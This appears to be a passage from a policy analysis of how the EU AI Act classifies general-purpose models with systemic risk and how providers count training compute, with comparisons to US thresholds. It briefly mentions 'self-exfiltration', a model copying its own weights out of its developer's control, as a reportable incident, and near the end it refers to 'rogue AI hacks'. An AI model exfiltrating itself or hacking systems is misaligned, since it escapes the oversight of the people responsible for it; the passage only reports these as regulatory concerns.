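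After an acceptance, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if it learns that the information it gave was incomplete, incorrect or misleading in some important way. The Commission can then reverse its decision.

### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can also classify a model as having systemic risk on its own initiative, or after a formal alert from the scientific panel, independent experts who advise the AI Office. The act can therefore cover a capable model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations.

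Annex XIII of the act contains the criteria. Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces the first of them: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute used in training, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. If the compute figure is not directly available, the Commission can infer it from the training's estimated cost, duration or energy consumption. The European Commission also mentions capability evaluations, the number of users, scalability and access to tools. The annex presumes a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to the model.

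The Commission can use a similar power against a provider that failed to notify it as required. The two kinds of designation have different consequences, which the table compares with those of the ordinary route.

| Route into the class | Who acts first | When the extra duties begin | How the provider can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption above 10^25 | The provider, by notifying | When the model meets the condition | Arguments with the notification |
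| Designation after a missing notification | The Commission | When the model met the condition, even if that was long before | No reassessment procedure in Article 52 |
| Designation under Annex XIII | The Commission, sometimes after an alert from the scientific panel | When the Commission informs the provider | A request for reassessment after six months, with new reasons |

The difference in timing is fair to a provider below the threshold, who had no reason to expect the extra duties. But a small, very capable model can be on sale for months before any of the extra duties apply. The Commission has to notice the model and gather evidence about it before designating it, without the advance warning of a notification.

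### The four duties of Article 55

The provider of a model with systemic risk must meet all the basic duties and four more. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets them out, it must

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, or red-teaming;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level that may come from the model's development, release or use;
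- track and document serious incidents, and report them and possible corrective measures to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The act does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable. Providers can follow a code of practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission and member states have judged adequate. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to models the act classifies as posing systemic risk. A provider that doesn't sign the code has to show that its own methods are adequate, for instance by comparing them with the code point by point, and can expect more questions from the AI Office. European technical standards will eventually replace the code.

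Some of these duties apply as soon as the model meets the condition, which can happen in the middle of a training run. They matter well before release because the model's weights are already worth stealing. The AI Office also counts serious security breaches as reportable incidents, including cases of "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of the developer's control.

The European threshold does more than the initial filter that Heim and Koessler recommended, because the act imposes all the duties on the basis of the presumption, without waiting for test results. The duties are flexible enough that a provider whose tests find little risk should have little to reduce, but it must still run the tests and secure the weights.

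### One model, many releases

After releasing a model, developers usually train it further, make smaller or faster versions and sell the results under new names. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run, and it treats everything the same provider develops from that run, before or after release, as the same model.

The provider therefore has to keep its documentation and risk assessment up to date but does not have to start again with every release. It also cannot reset the compute total to zero for each new version. If pre-training took 9 × 10^24 operations and two later rounds of training took 10^24 each, the provider would have to notify the Commission under the guidelines once it expected the total to reach 1.1 × 10^25. The guidelines arguably go further here than Recital 111, which refers to activities "prior to deployment".

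The rule also affects how soon older models must comply. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into line with the act. Because later versions count as the same model, this grace period can cover new releases. If a developer released a model in June 2025, then trained it further and released it under a new name in late 2026, the developer may still have until August 2027 to comply. A rival that released a model from a new pre-training run in late 2026 would have to comply immediately. The European Commission acknowledges that the grace period may still apply to a release "happening now", and that non-public details of the training process may be needed to tell whether a release is a new model.

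As a result, outsiders such as customers or journalists who see a powerful new product without any sign of a systemic-risk assessment cannot tell whether its provider is breaking the rules or is still within the grace period. The AI Office can ask providers directly, and it sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

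### When a modifier becomes a provider

Thousands of businesses fine-tune models they did not train, and the Commission did not want each of them to take on a provider's duties. It therefore treats a company that modifies another company's model as a new provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. One indicator of a significant change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

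Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to pre-train, so a modifier would need nearly 1.3 × 10^25 to meet the criterion, about 36 times what Meta's own fine-tuning took. Renting the chips alone would cost about $24 million at the average price of October 2026. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion and describes it as primarily forward-looking.

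It chose a fraction because the compute needed for a given modification grows with the size of the model. A fixed number would have put a heavier burden on companies that modify large models than on those making the same changes to small ones.

A modifier often does not know how much compute the original took. Providers have to record their computational resources for the authorities, but the information that the European Commission says they owe to companies building on their models does not include them. If the modifier cannot estimate the figure either, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant legal threshold:

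- for an original model with systemic risk, a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations;
- for any other general-purpose model, a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 operations.

These substitutes are much stricter for a modifier working on a large model. If the original took 6 × 10^25 operations, a modifier that knows this can use up to 2 × 10^25 before it becomes a provider, while one that doesn't know can use only a sixth of that. Companies planning heavy modifications therefore have good reason to find out the original's compute, and some reason to want developers to publish it.

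A company that modifies a model with systemic risk, and exceeds the compute threshold for modifications, takes on the same extra duties as the original developer. The law presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, and the company must notify the Commission. Its documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data need to cover only what it changed. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risks.

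Compute is a weaker guide to risk for modified models than for new ones, because a company could remove a model's safeguards using far less than a third of the original training compute. The one-third criterion is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that the change in systemic risk was significant, but a company relying on the criterion would not expect the Commission to do so.

The rules also leave a gap for models just below the threshold. Suppose the original model took 8 × 10^24 operations and another company adds 2.5 × 10^24. The modification is less than a third of the original, so the second company is not a provider by the Commission's criterion, yet the finished model took 1.05 × 10^25 operations in total. The same gap can arise for any original between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 operations, and closing it would presumably require a designation.

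### Models that stay in the company or out of Europe

A developer can try to avoid the act by keeping its model off the European market. If it supplies the model to another company outside the EU and clearly excludes use in the Union, but that customer sells a product containing the model in Europe anyway, the customer becomes the model's provider and the developer is not responsible. If the model was trained with more than 10^25 operations, the customer would have to report the training compute to the Commission, even though it did not train the model.

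It is less clear whether the act covers models that a company uses only internally. The act regulates models that a provider places on the EU market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. On this reading, a company could train a model with 10^26 operations, use it only for its own work and have no obligations to the Commission.

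The argument that such models may be covered rests on Recital 97. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model also counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. There is an exception if the use is purely internal and not essential for providing a product or service to others, it does not affect people's rights, and the model does not have systemic risk. A model trained above 10^25 operations is presumed to have systemic risk, so unless its provider has rebutted that presumption, it does not qualify for the exception even if the internal use is harmless.

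The Commission has been more careful in its later statements. Its guidelines count internal use of a model as placing it on the market if that use is essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or if it affects the rights of people in the Union. In its FAQ, the Commission says this applies "at least" in these cases, which leaves room for others. A model that writes the code of a chatbot with European customers might well be essential to that service, but it is less clear that a model is covered if it only helps researchers in California design its successor.

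There are good arguments against covering that last case. A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not create duties by itself. The binding definition of "placing on the market" requires a company to supply the model for distribution or use in the Union as part of a commercial activity, which a laboratory using its own model abroad is hardly doing. The act also exempts models used solely for scientific research and development. The case for coverage is good where internal use supports a European product but weak where it is research outside the Union.

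The Commission's view of the lifecycle may also bring some internal models under the act. If a company sells one version of a model in Europe and keeps a stronger version from the same pre-training run for its own staff, the Commission treats both as one model. The duty to assess and reduce risks would then seem to extend to the internal version. It would not extend to a model from a separate pre-training run that the company never intends to sell. The company would decide for itself whether Recital 97 applied, and if it concluded that the act did not cover the model, it would not notify the AI Office.

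## How is a model's training compute counted?

Developers have to estimate a model's training compute, which they can do from the chips they used or from the size of the model and the amount of training data. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives a formula for each method. A provider may use either method, or one of its own, as long as it judges the result accurate to within 30%.

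Both formulas are simple multiplications. Deciding which computations to count is harder, and that decision alone can determine whether a model's total exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

### Counting from the hardware

The hardware-based method multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

- C is the training compute, in FLOP.
- N is the number of chips.
- L is the time for which they ran, in seconds.
- H is the peak speed of one chip, in FLOP/s.
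- U is the utilisation, the average share of that peak speed the chips achieved.

If the number of chips changes during training, the provider applies the formula to each period separately and adds up the results. If the cluster contains several types of chip, H is the average of their peak speeds, weighted by the number of chips of each type.

A developer can take N and L from its job records and H from the manufacturer's data sheet. Utilisation is the weak point. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20% to 60% for language models, so a developer who merely guessed could be wrong by a factor of three. The Commission assumes 50% in its own examples. In one of them, an unnamed language model took 370,000 hours on H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s:

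370,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP

This method works for any training technique, but it gives only a total. If the same chips do two jobs at once and only one counts towards the threshold, the formula cannot separate them. It also misses computation on other companies' chips, such as when a developer pays for the output of a rival's model. Detailed records become unwieldy at scale. Erben and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips has a hardware failure about every 30 minutes, and they suggest that regulators accept averages instead of a log for each chip.

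### Counting from the model's size and data

The architecture-based method multiplies the number of passes through the network during training by the number of operations in each pass. For large language models of the usual "dense" kind, which use every parameter for every token, this simplifies to:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, counting a token again each time the model trains on it.

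The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token, and it has three parts:

- **Prediction (2).** The model multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running sum.
- **Passing the error back (2).** The software traces the error in the prediction back through each layer, with another multiplication and addition per parameter.
- **Working out the correction (2).** A last multiplication and addition determine how much the parameter itself should change.

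Engineers call the first part the forward pass and the other two the backward pass. The coefficient falls when a developer skips a part. If the developer freezes some of the parameters during fine-tuning, those parameters need no correction, so each takes four operations per token instead of six. Generating text requires only the forward pass, at two operations per parameter per token.

Because the formula multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, a small model can take more compute to train than a larger one. In the Commission's examples, a model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion tokens took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, while one with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens took 7.5 × 10^22.

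The formula leaves out part of the computation for attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each token to the others in a text. That part grows with the length of the text as well as the number of parameters. The Commission therefore limits the formula to "large" models, meaning those with many more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. This condition excludes almost no models, because one with a billion parameters would meet it even for texts of several billion tokens. The drafters probably meant the width of the network's layers, a far smaller number, rather than the number of parameters.

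### When only part of the network is active

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a routing component sends each token to only a few of the model's many sub-networks, called experts. The parameters in the other experts are not used for that token, so P should include only the active parameters.

Suppose a model has 600 billion parameters, uses 40 billion of them for each token, and trains on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP with only the active parameters, which is below the EU threshold, and 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP with all the parameters, which is above it.

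The AI Office's consultation draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), defined P as the number of parameters active in each forward pass. The final guidelines define P as the total number of parameters and apply the formula only to "some dense" models. The outcome should be the same, because a provider with a mixture-of-experts model has to use the underlying rule and count the operations in each pass. Erben and colleagues also recommend counting only active parameters. But if such a provider used the final formula without noticing the word "dense", it would overstate its compute, in this example fifteenfold.

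### Llama 3.1 405B, counted both ways

Meta has published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in its Llama 3 family, for outsiders to try both methods. The model has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15.6 × 10^12 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This matches the figure in Meta's paper on the model, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

For the hardware-based method, Meta's model card *Llama 3.1 8B*, which covers all three sizes of Llama 3.1, gives 30.84 million H100-hours for the largest. At peak speed, the chips would have performed about 1.1 × 10^26 operations in that time, so they must have averaged about 35% of peak to reach 3.8 × 10^25.

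But the paper reports utilisation of 38% to 43%, depending on the stage of training, and 41% for the main configuration of 16,384 chips. A provider that put 41% into the hardware formula would get 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly a fifth more than the architecture-based figure.

Lost time probably explains part of this gap. The published utilisation measures how fast the chips worked while training was running, but the chip-hours may include time when the chips were idle. Meta counted 466 interruptions in one 54-day period, most of them unplanned, and says useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time. If the share were exactly 90%, a utilisation of 41% during training would average 37% over the whole period.

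Attention could explain the rest. When Erben and colleagues included the operations that the simple formula omits, their total rose to 4.06 × 10^25. Over the same chip-hours, that is also 37% of peak. Nvidia's benchmarking instructions for the model also give a higher count than the simple formula does, at 2.17 × 10^16 operations for a training text of 8,192 tokens, or 9% more.

Other causes look less important. The chip-hours may include some fine-tuning, but that took only about 1% as much compute as pre-training. Developers sometimes save memory by having chips repeat calculations, which takes time without adding to the published utilisation, but Meta avoided this for texts of up to about 8,000 tokens.

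| Method | Estimate for Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|
| 6 × P × D | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Architecture-based, including attention | 4.1 × 10^25 |
| Hardware-based, at Meta's 41% utilisation | 4.5 × 10^25 |
| Hardware-based, at the Commission's assumed 50% | 5.5 × 10^25 |

All four estimates are far above 10^25, so the choice of method makes no legal difference for this model, though it could for a model a quarter of the size.

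The two methods are also not fully independent. Under Nvidia's instructions, utilisation is the number of operations the model needs for a training step divided by the number the chips could have done at peak speed in the same time. The first number comes from the model's architecture, so a developer that puts this utilisation into the hardware formula largely gets its architecture-based estimate back. This limits what anyone can learn from comparing the two estimates.

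### What a provider has to include

Under Recital 111 of the AI Act, cumulative training compute covers the computation used in every activity meant to make the model more capable before its release. The recital's examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. The Commission considers a full list of these activities impossible because training methods change too fast. As a general rule, it says providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

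A model's training compute always includes computation that directly updates its parameters, whether in pre-training, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. It also includes the compute used to produce any existing weights that the provider builds into the model, for instance by averaging several models or starting from an older one.

The rule also covers compute that 6 × P × D leaves out. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a problem, and the developer trains it on some or all of them. If the model writes ten tokens for every token it later trains on, writing takes 20 operations per parameter and training takes six, so a developer that applied the formula only to the training tokens would miss 77% of the compute. Erben and colleagues cite the extreme case of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Generating each move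 took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, and training on it took about 10^11.

The most contested item is synthetic data, which is training data an AI model has generated. If the data is not publicly accessible, the provider must count the forward passes that produced it, including those for data it discarded. In the Commission's example, a provider that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten counts the forward passes for all 100, because it could not have selected the ten without generating the rest.

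Whether a model crosses the threshold can depend on discarded data. Suppose a developer trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens of ordinary text and 1 trillion tokens of private synthetic text. The developer generated the synthetic text with Llama 3.1 405B and kept a tenth of the output.

| What the total includes | Total FLOP | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Training on all 16 trillion tokens | 6.7 × 10^24 | No |
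| The same, plus writing the 1 trillion tokens kept | 7.5 × 10^24 | No |
| The same, plus writing the 9 trillion tokens discarded | 1.5 × 10^25 | Yes |
| The same, plus the pre-training of Llama 3.1 405B | 5.3 × 10^25 | Yes |

Under the guidelines, the provider reports 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and has to notify the Commission. If it had kept half of the synthetic text instead of a tenth, the total would have been 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP and it would not have had to notify.

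A provider that buys synthetic data, or generates it with another company's closed model, may not know the size of the model that produced the data or how much data the seller discarded. The AI Office acknowledged this in its consultation draft and allowed "reasonable estimates" if the provider documented them. The final annex does not address this problem separately, so such a provider has to rely on the general margin of error.

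Industry objected to counting synthetic data at all. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an unsigned submission in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that developers rarely use a whole synthetic dataset in the final training run and cannot isolate the compute used to generate the part they do use. The Commission's rule avoids some of this difficulty because providers count everything they generated, whether or not they used it. The objection is stronger where a developer uses one dataset for several models. The annex does not explain how to divide the compute between them, so presumably the full amount counts towards each model. Recital 111 names synthetic data, so the Commission could hardly have left it out of the total.

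The above applies to the 10^25 threshold. For the lower 10^23 threshold, which helps determine whether a model is general-purpose, the Commission counts only computation that directly updates the parameters, so generating synthetic data does not count.

### What a provider may leave out

The annex lists six kinds of computation that providers need not count, and gives reasons for only three.

| Not in the total | Reason in the guidelines |
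|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | It may be indistinguishable from other public data |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | They only diagnose the model and do not improve it |
| Exploratory research and failed synthetic-data experiments | They help only through what people learn from them |
| Training the parent model in distillation | None |
| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models | None |
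| Recomputing activations to save memory | None |

The exemption for public data makes sense for a developer who collects text from the internet and who cannot tell which pages an AI model wrote. But the wording also seems to cover data that a developer generates and then publishes. The developer of the 70-billion-parameter model could arguably bring its total back down to 6.7 × 10^24, without changing the model, by publishing its synthetic text, including the text it rejected.

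The exemption for failed experiments fits awkwardly with the rule on discarded samples. A developer that generates 100 samples and rejects 90 counts the compute used to generate all 100, but if it rejects the whole batch, it counts none of that compute. If a batch yields very few usable samples, the developer therefore has some freedom to call it a failed experiment and start again.

In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model, known as the parent or teacher. One reason to leave out the parent's training, according to Erben and colleagues, is that nobody knows how to measure how much of it carries over into the data the parent produces. Without this exemption, every model distilled from Llama 3.1 405B, however small, would also start with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and exceed the threshold. The drawback is that a distilled model can be more capable than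 its compute count suggests. The exemption covers only the parent's training, so if the parent's outputs are private synthetic data, the provider still has to count the compute used to generate them.

A reward model is a separate model that scores outputs during reinforcement learning. The provider can leave out the compute used to train it, probably for similar reasons.

The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations, which take up a lot of memory. To save memory, developers can delete the activations and calculate them again when needed, which is called recomputation. In the extreme case, the chips repeat the entire forward pass and perform eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, without improving the finished model. A provider that estimates utilisation from how busy its chips were has to subtract these extra operations.

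### The Joint Research Centre study's proposal

Erben and colleagues propose a different approach, which they call "inclusionary by default." A computation counts unless the provider can show that it falls outside the definition. The provider would ask two questions to decide whether it does.

1. Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create training inputs that depend on the model's current state?

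If the answer to either question is yes, the computation counts. AlphaGo Zero's self-play counts because the positions it generated were useful mainly for training that version of the network. Running a teacher model that grades the student's answers in detail as the student learns also counts, but failed experiments do not.

Erben and colleagues propose a narrower rule on synthetic data than the Commission's. They would leave out the compute used to generate any synthetic data that developers could reuse to train other models. They compare such data to human writing, which developers use without counting the effort that went into it, and they don't want to treat a company that generates data in-house worse than one that buys it. They would count 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP for the 70-billion-parameter model, which would leave it below the threshold. They acknowledge that Recital 111 supports counting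 the compute they would leave out.

The study also counts less of the compute used to train existing weights than the Commission does. If a developer combined ten models of 10^25 FLOP each into one mixture-of-experts model, the Commission would count the total, 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest model's 10^25 FLOP, because the combined model is unlikely to be ten times as capable as a single one. They acknowledge that a developer could exploit this rule by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, but they have seen no evidence of this happening.

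They would spare providers from tracking small items in detail if these together make up less than 20% of the total. One example is preference tuning, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Preference tuning for Tülu 405B, the Allen Institute for AI's version of Llama, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the compute used in the original training. The regulator could still ask for the figure, because such a small step can change abilities that matter for safety.

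The study is, however, stricter than the guidelines on method. Providers would have to report both a hardware-based and an architecture-based estimate, and the geometric mean (the square root of their product) would decide whether a model was above the threshold. In a sample of 23 estimates, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The study's annex recommends the harmonic mean instead, apparently by mistake, but the two means are almost the same for estimates this close.

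The Commission chose to count more kinds of computation and to let providers measure them less precisely. It adopted neither the double report nor the 20% rule.

### The 30% margin

The guidelines accept any estimate that, in the provider's "best judgement", is accurate within 30% of the reported figure. The Commission allows this margin because it considers precise figures hard to obtain, especially before training has finished. In its consultation draft, the AI Office had accepted only approximations that changed the result by less than 5%.

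If a provider reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP with a 30 per cent margin of error, the true value could be between 6.3 × 10^24 and about 1.2 × 10^25. The model may therefore be above the threshold even though the provider has met the Commission's standard of accuracy.

A model whose training compute is honestly estimated at between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP may actually be above the threshold, and one estimated at between 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP may actually be below it.

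The threshold stays at 10^25 floating-point operations despite the 30% margin of error. The act applies to the actual amount of computation, and a provider must report its best estimate, not the lowest figure it can defend. It must also document its assumptions, method and uncertainties. The guidelines don't say what a provider should do if its best estimate is below the threshold but the upper end of its range is above it. Notifying the Commission is safer in that case, though it takes more work than keeping the calculation on file.

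The threshold is harder to enforce because providers can choose how to estimate compute. Suppose the architecture-based estimate for a model is 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP and the hardware-based estimate is 1.2 × 10^25, a gap equal to the average that Erben and colleagues found. If the true value is 10^25 or slightly more, both estimates are accurate within 30%. A provider could sincerely prefer the lower one and conclude that it need not notify, although the geometric mean of the two, 1.02 × 10^25, would put the model just above the threshold.

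None of this changes whether the largest models exceed the threshold. Llama 3.1 405B would be above it even if Meta's compute figure were 30% too high. The margin matters for developers planning a model close to the threshold, who also have the most to gain from a low estimate.

### Why every operation counts the same

Most large training runs have used 16-bit numbers, but developers have begun to use 8-bit ones. These are less precise but double an H100's peak speed, to 1,979 trillion operations a second according to Nvidia.

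The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. If it instead counted an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one, because it takes about half the chip time, a developer could switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers and double the size of its training run without changing its reported total. That would be bad for the regulator, because precision has little effect on the model's performance. Erben and colleagues report that a model trained with 32-bit operations performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations.

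Because operations count equally at any precision, the same hardware reaches the threshold sooner when precision is lower. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s need 29 days to perform 10^25 operations with 16-bit numbers, but about 15 days with 8-bit numbers. The architecture-based estimate stays the same because its formula does not include precision.

The hardware-based estimate does depend on numerical precision, through the peak performance H. Suppose a developer trains a model for 20 days on 10,000 H100s with 8-bit numbers, at 40% of the 8-bit peak. The correct total is 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer uses the 16-bit peak by mistake, it gets 6.8 × 10^24 and concludes that the model is below the threshold. This twofold error is well outside the 30% margin.

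Many training runs use more than one number format. The consultation draft told providers to use a weighted average of the peak speeds in that case, but the final annex mentions weighting only for different types of chip. Erben and colleagues suggest using the peak speed of the least precise format in use, a cautious approach that would overstate the compute.

Some experimental models take low precision much further. In BitNet, a design from 2023, most parameters use a single bit, and simple additions replace most multiplications. Erben and colleagues suggest that the coefficient of 6 could fall as low as 0.16 for such a model. With that coefficient, a model with the size and data of Llama 3.1 405B would count as only 10^24 FLOP. But they derive 0.16 from the energy the operations use rather than their number, which is hard to reconcile with their own advice to count all operations equally.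 If such designs became common among frontier models, the Commission would have to decide what counts as one operation.

### What Order 14110 left open

Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10^26 operations and specified the kind of operation, but it gave no formula for counting them and no margin of error. It also did not specify whether the total included synthetic data, existing weights or the training of a parent model. A developer that used 7 × 10^25 operations to update a model's parameters and another 5 × 10^25 to generate private training data could have argued that it had nothing to report. Under the Commission's rules, its total would be 1.2 × 10^26.

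The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have counted a combined multiplication and addition as two operations, the same convention that underlies the factor of 6 in the Commission's formula.

The order was clearer than the EU act about integer operations. It counted them as well as floating-point operations, while Article 51 measures training compute only in floating-point operations. The Commission's rule that precision makes no difference applies to floating-point numbers, and the guidelines do not explain how to count a training run that relies mainly on integers.

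## Does training compute still pick out the most capable models?

Training compute still separates large, capable models from small, weak ones, but it no longer reliably identifies the leading models. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A threshold of 10^26 therefore misses some of the models it was meant to find. The 10^25 threshold probably still catches many of them, but developers have not published enough to confirm this.

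A compute threshold can give regulators early notice of the newest leading models even if compute is only a rough proxy for capability, provided the threshold is well below the compute of the largest training runs. It is harder for a threshold to cover every model that reaches a fixed level of capability, because developers need less compute to reach that level each year.

### A correlation over many sizes

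The broadest evidence that training compute tracks capability is a chart of 231 language models that Erben and colleagues reproduce, in which models trained with more compute tend to have lower loss. But the models range from small early ones to very large ones, and a correlation over such a wide range can be strong even if compute ranks the few models at the top poorly.

Erben and colleagues call the correlation between training compute and capability weak, even when capability is averaged over many tasks. They suggest that for a single task, the choice of post-training technique may matter more than compute. They also think the correlation between pre-training compute and capability has weakened as developers have moved more of their effort into later stages.

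Training compute's weakness at predicting performance on single tasks is awkward for regulators, because many of the dangers they worry about come from one ability, such as finding software flaws, rather than from high average performance. Developers do specialise. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) found that several Claude models did better on a coding test than their overall capability predicted, and worse on a test involving images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse. Two models with the same training compute could therefore differ a good deal in the ability that worries regulators.

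### How fast the same capability gets cheaper

Better training methods let developers reach a given capability with fewer operations. Measuring how many fewer is difficult because the best models get nearly everything right on most benchmarks within a year or two, so old and new models have rarely been given the same tests.

Ho and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, dealt with this by putting models and tests on one scale. They collected 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted this formula to them:

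score = σ(α × (C − D))

- C is the model's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty.
- α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability.
- σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%.

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Because many models were tested on several benchmarks, the fit allows comparisons even between two models with no benchmark in common. The estimated capability is 1.60 for GPT-4 (March 2023), 2.09 for GPT-4.5 and 2.65 for GPT-5.

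A second formula brings in training compute, F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the value of extra compute, and b is the quality of the training methods. Developers have increased compute and improved their methods at the same time, so simply comparing old and new models cannot separate the two effects. Ho and colleagues estimated k within three families of Meta's models (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1). Meta trained the four models in each family at different sizes but with the same recipe, so differences in capability should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168. At that value, ten times as much compute adds 0.39 to a model's capability, roughly the gap between GPT-4 and the Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024.

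With k fixed, they calculated b for every model and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

If the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold a year, it falls tenfold, for example from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, in about 15 months (ln 10 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 1.3 years).

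The estimate is very uncertain, mainly because k differs between the three families. The Llama 3.1 models imply a twentyfold yearly gain, which Ho and colleagues distrusted but had no strong reason to exclude. They also got a higher figure, about ninefold, when they followed the models with the best training methods at each date instead of the most capable ones. Gains in language models do seem faster than gains in an earlier period of AI. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 16 months.

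| Basis of the estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, image classifiers | 1.7-fold | 53 months |
| Ho and colleagues, k from Llama 2 | 4-fold | 20 months |
| Ho and colleagues, k from Llama | 5-fold | 17 months |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 6-fold | 15 months |
| Ho and colleagues, models with the best methods | 9-fold | 13 months |
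| Ho and colleagues, k from Llama 3.1 | 20-fold | 9 months |

Their full range is wider still, from no gain to fiftyfold a year. It also assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many methods help little in small runs and much more in large ones. If so, the companies with the largest runs benefit most, and a developer with a tenth of their compute may need more than 15 months to catch up.

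The rate may also have increased. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on Epoch's capabilities index, which uses the same method, has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. An average that includes the slower years could understate the current pace.

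GPT-4 was trained with an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. If the compute needed to match a given model falls sixfold a year, a developer could have matched GPT-4 in March 2026, three years after its release, with about 9 × 10^22 FLOP. That is below even the Commission's 10^23 guide for calling a model general-purpose. If it falls fourfold a year, the figure is about 3 × 10^23, a thirtieth of the systemic-risk threshold.

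Training compute can still identify the most capable models despite these savings, because developers have usually used the savings to train larger models, which Erben and colleagues describe as the industry trend. As long as this trend holds, the most capable models also have the largest training runs, even though matching last year's capabilities takes less and less compute. Anthropic's figures are the best public evidence that the trend does not always hold.

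### What Anthropic disclosed

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the statement on 4 December 2026 in a discussion of how companies could pace the development of stronger models. In addition to giving the figure of 10^26, Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high, and that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capability. Kaplan still described compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

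Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made similar points the same day, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. McCandlish thinks compute tracks the frontier's advance less closely than outsiders expect. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum user relays a clarification from McCandlish that the totals include post-training and reinforcement learning. That rules out the simplest explanation for the low figures, that Anthropic counted only pre-training. It is less clear whether the totals also include the compute used to generate private synthetic data, which the Commission's rules would count.

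California and New York both define a frontier model by the 10^26 threshold, so most of the Claude models of 2026 fall outside that definition. The two laws may still cover Anthropic, because some of its models may exceed the threshold, and a company with even one such model is a frontier developer. In California, it would then have to meet the duties that apply to the company as a whole, but it would have to publish a transparency report only for new models above 10^26. A company whose models were all equally efficient, and all below 10^26, would have none of these duties.

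McCandlish said the rules did not cover an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, because they relied on the 10^26 compute threshold alone. Pho (2026) had reported in September, in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, that the state's law did not cover a hack involving OpenAI. The compute threshold may not explain every such gap, because a law can miss an incident for other reasons, such as a narrow definition of what companies must report.

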